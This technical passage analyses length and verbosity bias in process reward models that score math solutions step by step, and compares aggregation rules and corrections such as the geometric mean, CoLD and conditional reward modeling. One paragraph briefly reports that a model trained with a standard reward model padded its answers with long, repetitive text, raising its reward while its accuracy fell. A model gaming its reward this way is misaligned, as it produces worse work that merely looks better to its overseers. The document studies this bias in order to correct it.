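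The data contain 4,622 combinations of scorer and problem, drawn from 847 different problems. The table gives the percentage that flipped:

| Scorer | GSM8K, product | GSM8K, geometric mean | MATH-500, product | MATH-500, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6 | 5.8 | 31.2 | 13.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.6 | 6.5 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
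| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| Skywork-7B | 24.1 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0 | 11.6 | 21.0 | 8.9 |

The product flipped more often in all 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 10.9. After a correction for running 14 tests, the difference was statistically significant in 11 of them. The exceptions were Qwen-7B on both benchmarks and RLHFlow-8B on GSM8K.

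Zheng repeated the analysis without the cases where the copy had replaced either rule's original choice. Across the remaining 4,459 combinations, the average difference was 9.9 points. In every remaining flip, the rule had switched to the copy with the missing step.

Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result. Among MATH-500 problems where both rules originally selected a correct solution, the product flipped more often at all five difficulty levels. The gap was 7 to 11 points and didn't steadily rise or fall with difficulty.

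The size of the effect depends on the scorer, ranging from about 27 points for InternLM2-1.8B on GSM8K to less than one for Qwen-7B. With the replaced winners excluded, Qwen-7B had five GSM8K problems where only the product flipped and none where only the geometric mean did. On MATH-500, the counts were seven and one. The p-values are 0.0625 and 0.0703, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five cases are too few to reach that threshold, since the p-value is 0.0625 even when all five go the same way. On the full data, the Qwen results are even less conclusive, with p-values of 0.549 and 0.503.

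The choice between the product and the geometric mean also had no clear effect on Qwen-7B's accuracy on the unedited pools. On MATH-500, the two rules differed by three correct answers out of 500. On GSM8K, each rule got 447 of 500 problems right. They selected different solutions to 121 problems, but both solutions were correct in 107 of these cases. These results don't prove that the rules are equally accurate, since the 95% interval on MATH-500 runs from a 2.0-point advantage for the product to a 0.8-point advantage for the geometric mean.

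A flip is also not necessarily harmful, because the copy usually keeps the correct final answer, and a pipeline that needs only the answer may lose nothing by selecting it. An earlier summary of the benchmark recorded no flips from a right answer to a wrong one, but the surviving records are too incomplete to confirm this. The flip rate also doesn't estimate how often the product goes wrong in ordinary use, because real pools rarely contain both a strong solution and a copy of it with one step missing.

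Human readers also favored the geometric mean. On 200 cards where the two rules disagreed after a deletion, most readers preferred the geometric mean's choice on 113 and the product's on one. They had no preference on 84 and split on the other two. But the solutions on these cards differed in length by design, so readers may have responded to length as well as to the missing step. In the stress test, the product clearly favors shortened copies, but readers rarely saw a difference in quality between the rules' choices from unedited pools, where they had no preference on 374 of 420 cards.

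StrictPRMBench is a preprint by a single author, Zheng, and its current version corrects or withdraws several earlier claims. Zheng no longer relies on results for pools of eight or on repeated runs with different random seeds, because the records needed to check them are missing. A test of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer now covers 143 problems instead of 600, and its result, 13 flips under the product and 8 under the geometric mean, is inconclusive. He also withdrew a replication by three experts after an audit found that their completed workbooks were identical files.

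Other researchers can recalculate the published flip rates, but they can't try a new aggregation rule on the same test because the public files lack step scores for the shortened copies that went into the pools. The files do include step scores for the separate comparison of necessary and inert deletions, so a developer can check how often a new rule rewards the removal of a necessary step. All the solutions are mathematical and come from one model, so a developer with a different pipeline should run the deletion test on its own solutions.

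### Rewording steps at greater length

Deleting steps mainly tests how the number of steps affects the score. To test for verbosity bias, the developer must keep the number of steps fixed and change the amount of text in each.

PRMs appear to differ in how much text they favor. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) used two RLHFlow PRMs to guide the same solution-writing model with the same search budget. Search with the first PRM consistently used more tokens than search with the second, nearly twice as many. The paper suggests that the training data may be the cause, since steps averaged 58.4 tokens for the first PRM and 46.6 for the second. This is plausible, but the two PRMs differ in other ways, and the comparison didn't hold the content of the steps fixed.

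*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran a more direct test. (The lead author is not the author of StrictPRMBench.) It took solutions to problems from MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a set of varied grade-school problems, and lengthened their steps either by writing each step twice or by having the language model DeepSeek expand each step slightly. DeepSeek was instructed to preserve each step's meaning, leave any errors in place and keep the same number of steps. A manual check of 300 pairs found that 95.3% of the rewritten versions kept their meaning.

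The same PRM then scored the original and lengthened steps, and the longer ones consistently scored higher. Zheng and colleagues plot the result but don't give an average increase, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The only lengthened steps in the plot are DeepSeek's. These may have scored higher because they were clearer, were closer in style to the PRM's training data, or stated a reason that the originals left implicit. Writing a step twice lengthens it without changing its style, though the unusual repetition might itself affect the score. Scoring steps that DeepSeek reworded at their original length would help separate the effect of length from that of DeepSeek's style.

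In a second test, Zheng and colleagues pooled eight original solutions with a lengthened version of each, then ranked all 16 by their minimum step score. Each lengthened version has as many steps as its original, so any preference between the two must come from the step scores. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH500, the selected solutions had average lengths of 459 under Math-Shepherd, 547 under EurusPRM-Stage1 and 595 under Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The paper doesn't give an average length for the pools, so these figures show that the PRMs differ but not how far each one departs from a neutral choice. A developer who repeats the test should also report how often the lengthened version beats its own original, where 50% would mean no preference. Zheng and colleagues then designed a correction for the bias they found.

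### When the two biases offset or reinforce each other

Multiplying step scores favors solutions with fewer steps, while the verbosity bias reported in *CoLD* favors longer steps. These effects can add up or cancel, depending on how the solutions differ in step count and step length.

They reinforce each other when the same text can be cut into either a few long steps or many short ones. Imagine a PRM that scores sound steps 0.97 if they have 60 words and 0.95 if they have 30. A 600-word solution cut into 10 steps then has a product of 0.737, as in the earlier segmentation example, while the same solution cut into 20 steps has a product of

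$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.358.$$

In the earlier example, the shorter steps kept the score of 0.97, and the product fell only to 0.544. The number of steps therefore explains the drop from 0.737 to 0.544, and the PRM's lower scores for shorter steps explain the further drop to 0.358. A developer can make the same calculation after any splitting test, though the second drop may also include a penalty for steps that break off mid-thought.

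The two biases offset each other when a solution has both more steps and longer ones. With the same PRM, a solution with 10 steps of 30 words each has a product of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$, and one with 16 steps of 60 words each has a product of $0.97^{16} \approx 0.614$. The second solution has more than three times as many words but scores almost the same. A test that compared solution scores only with total word count could therefore miss both biases.

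This balance depends on the aggregation rule. Under the geometric mean, the terse solution scores 0.95 and the verbose one 0.97. The geometric mean removes the step-count penalty but not the verbosity bias, so the pipeline now scores the longer solution clearly higher. The minimum gives the same two scores in this example. A sum of step scores gives 9.5 and 15.5, because it rewards additional steps as well as the longer text in each.

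A developer can look for verbosity bias in existing scores by comparing correct solutions to the same problem with a regression such as

$$\log G_{ij} = a_i + b\,T_{ij} + c\,W_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the geometric mean of the step scores of solution $j$ to problem $i$, $T_{ij}$ is its number of steps, and $W_{ij}$ is its average number of words per step. The term $a_i$ absorbs differences between problems, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. A positive $c$ means solutions with wordier steps receive higher step scores. The geometric mean works better here than the product because the product would mix in the step-count penalty.

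The regression works poorly if $T$ and $W$ always change together, as they do when a model writes either many short steps or a few long ones. It also can't rule out that wordier steps are clearer or more careful. In both cases the developer needs the edited solutions, where rewording changes the amount of text without changing the number of steps.

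## Correcting the score for length

The simplest correction changes only the aggregation rule. It uses the step scores the pipeline already has, so it requires no training and no further runs of the PRM.

### Dividing by a power of the number of steps

The product and the geometric mean are the two ends of one family of rules. Each rule in the family adds the logarithms of the step scores and divides the sum by a power of the number of steps:

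$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{T^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t.$$

The rule ranks solutions as the product does when $\alpha = 0$, because the divisor is then 1, and as the geometric mean does when $\alpha = 1$. Values in between keep part of the penalty for extra steps. If every step scores $p$, then $R_\alpha = T^{1-\alpha}\log p$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ a solution needs four times as many steps to double its penalty, compared with twice as many under the product. Google's translation team also switched from dividing by the length to dividing by a power of it.

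Removing the whole penalty has a cost. Take a 50-step solution with one step at 0.1 and the other 49 at 0.97. Its geometric mean is

$$\left(0.1 \times 0.97^{49}\right)^{1/50} \approx 0.927,$$

which beats a sound 5-step solution with every step at 0.92. The product ranks this pair correctly, by 0.659 to 0.022, but it gets the earlier pair of solutions A and B wrong, preferring the flawed 8-step solution to the sound 25-step one. An exponent of 0.5 ranks both pairs correctly. The sound 5-step solution scores −0.19 against −0.54 for the flawed 50-step one, and B scores −0.15 against −0.26 for A.

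That only weakly supports 0.5 in particular, because almost any exponent would do the same. The table gives the exponents that rank the sound solution first in these two pairs and in two others. In each flawed solution, every step scores 0.97 except the one shown.

| Sound solution | Flawed solution | Exponents that rank the sound one first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps at 0.97 | 8 steps, one at 0.60 | Above 0.04 |
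| 5 steps at 0.92 | 50 steps, one at 0.10 | Below 0.96 |
| 40 steps at 0.97 | 5 steps, one at 0.75 | Above 0.52 |
| 5 steps at 0.88 | 50 steps, one at 0.60 | Below 0.50 |

No exponent gets all four right. The best value depends on how often each kind of pair occurs, which in turn depends on the PRM, the segmentation rule and the model that writes the solutions. A developer therefore has to fit the exponent on problems held out for the purpose.

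Fitting the exponent only requires trying values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on with the stored step scores. Best-of-N accuracy is an insensitive measure for choosing among them, since it barely differed between the two ends of the range in Zheng's comparison. A more sensitive measure is how well the score separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

The exponent with the best discrimination may still leave a length bias. If long attempts in the held-out pools are more often wrong, fitting will favor a small exponent because penalizing length helps identify right answers. At any exponent below 1, if every step in two sound solutions has the same score, the shorter solution ranks higher. A developer who needs a score that treats sound solutions alike regardless of length should therefore repeat the test on pairs of correct solutions after fitting.

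The exponent also doesn't change the ranking among candidates with the same number of steps, because their sums are all divided by the same number. If a PRM is poor at telling correct 50-step solutions from incorrect ones, no choice of $\alpha$ will improve that.

### Estimating the exponent from a splitting test

A developer without labeled solutions can get a rough starting value by splitting steps and scoring them again. Suppose that cutting every step in two multiplies the sum of the log scores by $g$. The number of steps doubles, so the solution score stays the same if

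$$2^{\alpha} = g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha = \log_2 g.$$

When each step is split in two, calibrated scores leave the sum of log scores unchanged, so $g = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. If the PRM gives each half the same score as the whole step, the sum doubles and $\alpha = 1$. Real PRMs may fall in between. For example, if 10 steps at 0.97 become 20 steps at 0.978, the sum grows by a factor of 1.46, so $\alpha$ is about 0.55.

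The geometric mean can change with how a solution is divided into steps, even when the PRM is well calibrated. Splitting each of ten steps scored 0.97 into two halves scored 0.985 raises the geometric mean from 0.97 to 0.985, although the text and its chance of being correct are unchanged. An exponent estimated this way makes the score less sensitive to where the steps are divided, but it may not be the exponent that selects the most correct answers.

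### A comparison that favored the geometric mean

*Grounding the Score* compared the geometric mean with four other rules on problems with images. Three versions of the model InternVL2.5 each wrote eight solutions per problem, and a PRM chose among them. The correctness rate is the share of steps with a positive reward. The first-error rule divides the position of the first negative step by the number of steps. The streak score rewards runs of correct steps, and weighted correctness gives later steps more weight. Overall accuracy was as follows:

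| Rule | 8B model | 26B model | 38B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 41.7% | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| First-error position | 41.3% | 46.3% | 54.7% |
| Correctness rate | 41.0% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Streak score | 40.7% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Weighted correctness | 39.5% | 44.0% | 52.5% |

The geometric mean came first with all three models, but it beat the first-error rule by half a point or less. The comparison doesn't include the product or the minimum. All five rules adjust for the number of steps in some way, so the results can't show whether adjusting helps.

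The method in this paper also gave the geometric mean an advantage over some of its rivals. When a step relies on a doubtful reading of the image, the method shrinks the step's reward toward zero without changing its sign. The correctness rate and the first-error rule use only the sign, so this change doesn't affect them. But using the reward's size isn't enough to do well, because weighted correctness also uses it and came last.

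Few of the solutions were long. A separate check in the same paper used a sample of 415 solutions with 1,780 steps in total, or about four each. With so few steps, one bad score still lowers the geometric mean a lot. One step at 0.1 and three at 0.97 give a mean of 0.55, compared with 0.927 in the 50-step example. The result is therefore a poor guide to pools in which some solutions have 50 steps.

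### How CoLD corrects the step scores

Verbosity bias is already present in the step scores, so no exponent on the number of steps can remove it. Zheng and colleagues' correction, CoLD, changes each step score before aggregation. It has two correction terms and a training method that fits one of them together with the PRM.

The simpler term is a length penalty, which subtracts $\beta\,\ell(x)$ from the score of a step $x$, where $\ell(x)$ is the step's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read. In the main results $\beta$ is 0.0001, so a 100-token step loses 0.01. The penalty is the same for a necessary calculation as for padding of the same length.

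The other term comes from a bias estimator, a language model with half a billion parameters that outputs a number $b(x)$ for each step. Zheng and colleagues scramble its input so that it picks up length and wordy style rather than mathematics. They randomly shift each token's number in the vocabulary by up to five places, which replaces many of the words but keeps the length. Without the scrambling, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2% to 47.2%, which suggests that the estimator was picking up some of the meaning. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts $b(x)$ to a number between 0 and 1.

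Joint training fits the PRM's score $r(x)$ and the estimator $b(x)$ at the same time. One part of the training loss makes the product $r(x)\,\sigma(b(x))$ match the correctness labels. A second part pushes the correlation between $r(x)$ and step length toward zero, and a third strengthens the correlation between $b(x)$ and step length. This is meant to make $r$ capture correctness and $b$ capture length.

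At scoring time, CoLD computes

$$r^*(x) = r(x)\,\sigma(b(x)) - c\,\sigma(b(x)) - \beta\,\ell(x),$$

where the constant $c$ sets the strength of the correction. Zheng and colleagues describe the subtraction as a counterfactual. From the score of the actual step, they take away an estimate of what a step of the same length would score with its correctness removed. Nobody can observe such a step, so the estimate is a stand-in, as they acknowledge.

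Rearranging the formula makes its behavior easier to see:

$$r^*(x) = -\bigl(c - r(x)\bigr)\,\sigma(b(x)) - \beta\,\ell(x).$$

The paper recommends $c = 1.1$ as a good general setting. Since $r(x)$ is below 1, the bracket is then positive, so a larger estimate of bias always lowers the score, and lowers it more for a doubtful step than for a sound one. Suppose a terse step has $\sigma(b) = 0.3$ and a wordy version has 0.5. Ignoring the small length penalty, the score falls from −0.06 to −0.10 for a sound step with $r = 0.9$, and from −0.27 to −0.45 for a doubtful step with $r = 0.2$.

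The formula is sure to penalize wordiness only if $c$ is at least 1. With a smaller $c$, the effect depends on the step's original score, and the correction can reward wordiness. For one of the three solution-writing models, $c = 0.7$ worked best. At that value, the corrected score of the step with $r = 0.9$ rises from 0.06 to 0.10 when the step becomes wordier.

Corrected scores can be negative and are no longer probabilities. They still work with the minimum, which Zheng and colleagues used, but a developer would have to rescale them before using the product or any rule with an exponent. The correction also does not remove the minimum's own step-count bias.

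### CoLD's results

Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD on pools of 16 solutions, scoring each solution by its lowest step score, as in their rewording test. The table shows the accuracy and length of the selected solutions, averaged over MATH500 and GSM-Plus.

| Solutions written by | No correction | Length penalty only | CoLD without joint training | Full CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9%, length 440 | 58.2%, length 398 | 60.1%, length 315 | 61.5%, length 258 |
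| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2%, length 445 | 48.4%, length 381 | 49.2%, length 308 | 49.3%, length 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8%, length 350 | 44.7%, length 328 | 45.5%, length 284 | 45.9%, length 276 |

The full method gained 3.6 points with Llama's solutions and about one point with the others. The penalty alone shortened the selections but barely changed accuracy. (For Llama on MATH500, the penalty-only accuracy is 44.8% in one of the paper's tables and 43.2% in another. The average of 58.2% matches the 44.8% figure.) Four other corrections, designed for general reward models, did worse. Three lowered average accuracy for all three solution-writing models, and the fourth lowered it for two.

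A developer who uses somebody else's PRM can train just the estimator, without retraining the PRM. This took about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Zheng and colleagues tried it with three published PRMs and the same three solution-writing models. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.2 points in eight of the nine combinations and fell by 0.9 points in the other, EurusPRM-Stage1 with MetaMath's solutions. The selected solutions were shorter in all nine.

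CoLD also improved accuracy on MATH500 when stronger models wrote the solutions. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-v3.1, though the second gain amounts to ten problems out of 500.

### Why shorter selections are weak evidence

A correction that goes too far also selects shorter solutions. Zheng and colleagues varied the strength of CoLD's length penalty, with these averages for Llama's solutions:

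| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.7% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 56.8% | 202 |
| 0.001 | 60.6% | 222 |
| 0.0001 | 61.5% | 258 |
| 0.00001 | 60.6% | 281 |

The strongest penalty gave the shortest selections, so it would have looked best if judged by length alone, but it was the least accurate setting. Compared with no correction, it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for one solution writer and by about 12 to 13 points for the other two.

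The pools also exaggerate the fall in length, because half of each pool consists of lengthened copies. If a correction leads to selecting an original instead of its copy, the selected solution gets shorter but the answer stays the same. An ordinary pool has no such pairs, so the same correction would probably shorten its selections less. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the step scores improved, because a better answer usually requires choosing a different original solution.

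Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by plotting the scores of original and lengthened steps after the correction. The two distributions look much more alike than before, which supports the claim that CoLD reduces verbosity bias. Counting how often each lengthened version still scores higher than its original would also show whether the PRM is now biased toward terse steps.

Joint training raises a different problem, because length is sometimes informative. Zheng and colleagues themselves note that extremely short steps often fail to express valid reasoning. Suppose 90% of long steps and 70% of short steps are correct, and the PRM has no information except length. Its best scores are then 0.9 and 0.7, which correlate with length. A PRM whose scores did not correlate with length would have to score both kinds the same, losing the information that long steps are more often correct.

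Zero correlation between score and length doesn't rule out length bias either. If steps of 20, 60 and 100 tokens score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is zero, although length changes the score. Bias can also be present when the correlation pooled across prompts is low, as Lamparth and colleagues' results showed.

CoLD only discourages correlation between score and length, and it also trains on correctness labels, so it can keep useful information about length where the labels support it. It would be more exact to penalize the difference in score between a step and a reworded version with the same meaning. The PRM could then still score short steps lower when they are worse.

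### Training the product as one probability

CoLD takes the aggregation rule as given. Another approach trains the PRM so that a particular rule has a clear meaning. In Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed, that rule is the product. (This is not the group behind *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.)

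The model estimates $h_t$, the probability that a solution first enters a wrong state at step $t$, given that it hasn't entered one before. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The solution score is the probability that this never happens:

$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - h_t).$$

An error that the writer can still repair doesn't count as a wrong state. In principle, this avoids the gap between the chance that every step is correct and the chance that the answer is right.

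For a right solution, the training loss is $-\log S_T$. For a wrong solution whose first wrong state comes at step $z$, there are two losses:

$$-\log\left[h_z\prod_{t=1}^{z-1}(1-h_t)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log(1 - S_T).$$

Much of this is similar to standard PRM training. The loss $-\log S_T$ is a sum of ordinary step losses, and the first loss for wrong solutions is also a sum of step losses, up to the first error. A standard PRM trained only on those steps would minimize the same quantities if its loss were summed over steps. Only $-\log(1 - S_T)$ applies to the product as a whole and can't be split into separate step losses.

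Adding losses over steps makes small shortfalls in step scores accumulate in long solutions. If each step of a correct 30-step solution scores 0.97, the total loss is 0.91, compared with 0.03 if each scores 0.999. Training on long correct solutions therefore pushes the scores of safe steps close to 1, which is necessary for the product of the step scores to be accurate.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the score still falls as steps are added, but only by as much as the extra risk warrants. The probabilities may be accurate at the solution lengths in the training data but not at longer ones. A leftover $h_t$ of 0.01 on each safe step lowers the score of a 10-step solution to 0.90, which may do little harm, but lowers the score of a 50-step solution to 0.61.

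In the best-of-N tests, the method stayed accurate as the number of candidates grew. With solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500, its accuracy rose from 53.0% with 8 candidates to 56.6% with 128, while a standard PRM went from 54.2% to 54.6%. The labels for the first wrong state were essential, because without the loss that uses them, accuracy was 47.0% with 8 candidates and fell to 38.2% with 128. Training a product score mainly on whether answers are right is evidently not enough to make it reliable.

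The main experiments examine length only when the reward model is used to train a solution writer. Training with a standard PRM produced long, repetitive responses whose reward rose as their accuracy fell, and training with the conditional model did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the conditional model's more precise credit for each step. The form of the reward may also contribute, because each step earns $\log(1 - h_t)$, which is never positive, so extra steps can't increase the total. The result is good evidence that training with the conditional model avoids one kind of padding, but it doesn't show whether the score favors the shorter of two correct solutions in a pool.

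### Votes that count against an answer

A developer can also leave the solution scores alone and change how a weighted vote uses them. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the best weight for each vote on the assumption that the sampled solutions are independent given the true answer. For a solution with score $s$, it is

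$$w = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the solution-writing model answers the problem correctly and $m$ is the number of different answers in the pool. The weight is negative if a score is typical enough of wrong solutions.

Suppose the model is right half the time and has given three different answers, so the second term is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose also that a score of 0.3 is four times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, and that a score of 0.9 is four times as common among right ones. A vote with a score of 0.3 then weighs −0.69, and one with a score of 0.9 weighs 2.08. If five solutions give the answer 12 and one gives 18, all with scores of 0.3, and one gives 15 with a score of 0.9, the totals are −3.47 for 12, −0.69 for 18 and 2.08 for 15, so 15 wins. A majority vote would choose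 12, and so would a vote weighted by the raw scores, by 1.5 to 0.9.

The practical version replaces the full formula with $w = \text{logit}(s) - \text{logit}(b)$, where $\text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$ and $b$ is a threshold fitted on labeled problems. A solution that scores below $b$ has a negative weight, so it counts against its answer. Kuang and colleagues tested this version on 35 pairs, each combining a PRM with a model that writes solutions. On average, it exceeded the ordinary weighted vote's best accuracy with 37.1% of the computation on the MATH training problems and 21.3% on MATH500.

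The benefit varied between PRMs. With 32 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy averaged over five solution writers rose from 58.2% to 61.2% for a Llama-based PRM trained by RLHFlow. For a PRM trained on PRM800K, it went from 56.1% to 56.0%. Estimating the full formula directly usually did worse than the simple threshold, partly because the estimate of $q$ was off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs.

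The weight depends on a solution's score and not on its length, so it inherits any length bias in the score and can worsen its effects. Suppose the solution score is the product of the step scores and $b$ is 0.5. A sound 25-step solution with every step at 0.97 scores 0.467 and gets a weight of −0.13. Three such solutions would count against the right answer, whereas in an ordinary weighted vote they would add 1.4 to its total. A sound 8-step solution with the same step scores gets 0.784 and a weight of 1.29. Kuang and colleagues don't specify how they combined step scores into solution scores, and they report how the best threshold varies with the model that writes the solutions but not with length.

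Extending their formula to include length would deal with this. The evidence from a score and a step count together splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(s, T \mid \text{right})}{P(s, T \mid \text{wrong})} = \log\frac{P(s \mid T, \text{right})}{P(s \mid T, \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{P(T \mid \text{right})}{P(T \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The first term compares a solution's score only with the scores of other solutions of the same length. This could mean a lower threshold for long solutions. With $b = 0.3$, the 25-step solution would get a weight of 0.72. The second term is the evidence from length itself, which a developer can include for accuracy or leave out for fairness to long solutions. When length is used as evidence, $T$ should be relative to the other candidates for the same problem, since otherwise it mostly measures the problem's difficulty. Each band of lengths also needs enough labeled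 solutions, and long ones are often scarce.

### Limiting the share of correct steps by a verdict

Some judges mark each step right or wrong and also give a verdict on the whole solution. A pipeline can combine the two by letting the verdict $v$ set an upper limit on the share of steps marked right:

$$R = \min\left(v, \frac{\text{number of steps marked right}}{T}\right).$$

The share alone dilutes errors as the arithmetic mean does. One wrong step lowers it to 0.80 in a 5-step solution but only to 0.98 in a 50-step one. If both solutions get a verdict of 0.2, both score 0.2, so the extra steps no longer raise the longer one's score. For correct solutions with a verdict of 1, the average score depends on how often the judge wrongly rejects a step, and that rate has no built-in link to the number of steps.

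This removes dilution only when the judge catches the error. If the judge misses it and gives the 50-step solution 0.95, that solution scores 0.95, while the 5-step one scores at most 0.80 even with the same verdict. Any bias in the verdict also carries over into the score. Developers should therefore test both the verdict and the combined score for length bias.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends first on how much the candidates for a single problem differ in length. Switching from the product to the geometric mean changes the ratio of two log scores by the ratio of their step counts. If the longest candidate has 1.3 times as many steps as the shortest, this factor is at most 1.3, and the rule that fits the labels is usually adequate. If it has ten times as many, the factor can reach 10, and the choice of exponent can decide many comparisons.

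"Labeled problems" in the table means a few hundred held-out problems with known answers, of the kind the pipeline will face.

| What the step scores estimate | Similar lengths | Varied lengths, with labeled problems | Varied lengths, no labeled problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of each step (human or judge labels) | Product | Fitted exponent | Exponent from a splitting test, compared with the minimum |
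| Chance of a right answer (Monte Carlo labels) | Last step | Last step, compared with other rules | Last step |
| A warning, not a probability | Minimum | Minimum relative to sound solutions of similar length | Minimum |

When the step labels come from humans or a judge, the length exponent is worth fitting because there is a sum to normalize. The last-step rule has no sum, and its main precaution is to discard unfinished candidates before ranking the rest.

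Adjusting the minimum requires a set of solutions known to be correct. The developer ranks candidates by where each one's minimum falls among the minimums of correct solutions of similar length. In the earlier example of a PRM with a long lower tail, the average minimum was 0.80 for correct 4-step solutions and 0.61 for correct 49-step ones. A minimum of 0.65 is therefore above average for a 49-step solution but well below average for a 4-step one. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it also raises the scores of long flawed solutions, so the developer should check that accuracy doesn't fall.

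If the rewording test shows verbosity bias, the developer should correct the step scores before fitting an exponent or a threshold, because the correction changes the best value of each. CoLD's estimator is a reasonable choice when the PRM can't be changed. Conditional Reward Modeling makes more sense for a team that is training a PRM anyway and has labels for the first wrong step. When the pipeline chooses an answer by voting, a fitted threshold is an easy option unless most long correct solutions score below it.

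The best exponent can change when the developer uses a new solution-writing model, a new PRM or a different way of splitting solutions into steps. The developer should then refit the exponent on new samples and compare pairs of correct solutions again.

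## How far step scoring can be trusted as solutions get longer

A pipeline can be free of length bias and still work poorly on long solutions. Correcting for length makes the scores of short and long solutions comparable, but it adds no information about which of two long solutions is right. Each extra step is also another one that the PRM can score incorrectly.

### False alarms over many steps

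Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and the pipeline rejects any solution with a flagged step. It then rejects a correct solution of $T$ steps with probability

$$1 - 0.98^T,$$

which is 18% for 10 steps and 64% for 50. To keep the figure at 18% for 50 steps, the PRM would have to flag only 0.4% of correct steps. A developer can get there by demanding a lower score before flagging a step, but more wrong steps then pass.

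For some PRMs, 2% is optimistic. The Qwen PRM in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* flagged about 4.6% of correct steps and 31% of wrong ones on *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark with 83,456 step labels on 6,216 samples, or about 13 steps each. If those rates held at every length and the errors were independent, the PRM would flag at least one step in the following shares of solutions:

| Solution | 10 steps | 50 steps |
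|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 38% | 91% |
| One step wrong | 55% | 93% |

At 10 steps, a flag is some evidence of an error. At 50 steps it is almost worthless, because nearly every solution has one.

These numbers depend heavily on whether the PRM's errors are independent across steps. Suppose the PRM wrongly flags 20% of the steps in one out of ten correct solutions, perhaps because it handles an unusual notation badly, and flags no steps in the others. The overall false-alarm rate per step is still 2%, but the pipeline rejects only 9% of correct 10-step solutions and at most 10% at any length.

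### How noise can hide an error

Most pipelines compare scores instead of rejecting solutions outright. A simple model shows what happens to discrimination when they do. Take a correct and an incorrect solution with the same number of steps. Suppose the incorrect one has a single error, which lowers the logarithm of its product by 2, and each step in both solutions adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap between the two log scores then averages 2, with a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2T}$, and the correct solution scores higher with probability

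$$D(T) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{0.3\sqrt{2T}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real PRM. The last two columns of the table change the assumption of independent noise:

| Steps | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 between steps of a solution | Half the noise shared by both solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
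| 20 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Dividing by the number of steps doesn't change the ranking of solutions of equal length, so the geometric mean discriminates between them exactly as well as the product does.

Correlated errors can make discrimination decline faster or slower. It declines faster if the PRM tends to err in the same direction throughout a solution, because the errors don't cancel. If the noise comes from the problem and affects both solutions alike, it cancels when their scores are compared.

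The decline also depends on incorrect solutions having only one error, whatever their length. If they had one error for every 20 steps, an 80-step solution would have four, which would lower its log score by 8 and bring discrimination back to 0.98. Length can therefore make incorrect solutions easier to recognize, provided that the PRM also gives low scores to the later errors.

The minimum, by contrast, almost always ranks these solutions correctly even at 80 steps, because the noise moves each step's log score by about 0.3, while the error lowers one step's by 2. It is vulnerable to rare but severe false alarms. If 2% of correct steps score as low as wrong ones, its discrimination falls from 0.91 at 10 steps to 0.68 at 50, even if the PRM catches every error. How fast reliability falls with length therefore depends on the rule for combining scores and on whether the PRM makes many small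 scoring errors or a few large ones.

### Four kinds of verifier in 14 domains

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence, comparing four kinds of reward model. The discriminative ORM and PRM output only scores. The generative ORM and PRM write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. The generative ORM judges only whether the answer is right, while the generative PRM judges each step in turn and stops at the first error.

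All four kinds learned from the same solutions to questions in 14 domains, including law, chemistry, history and engineering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supplied the step labels. The test set had 2,063 questions. With 16 candidates per question, best-of-N accuracy was as follows for two of the models that wrote solutions:

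| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 59.7% |

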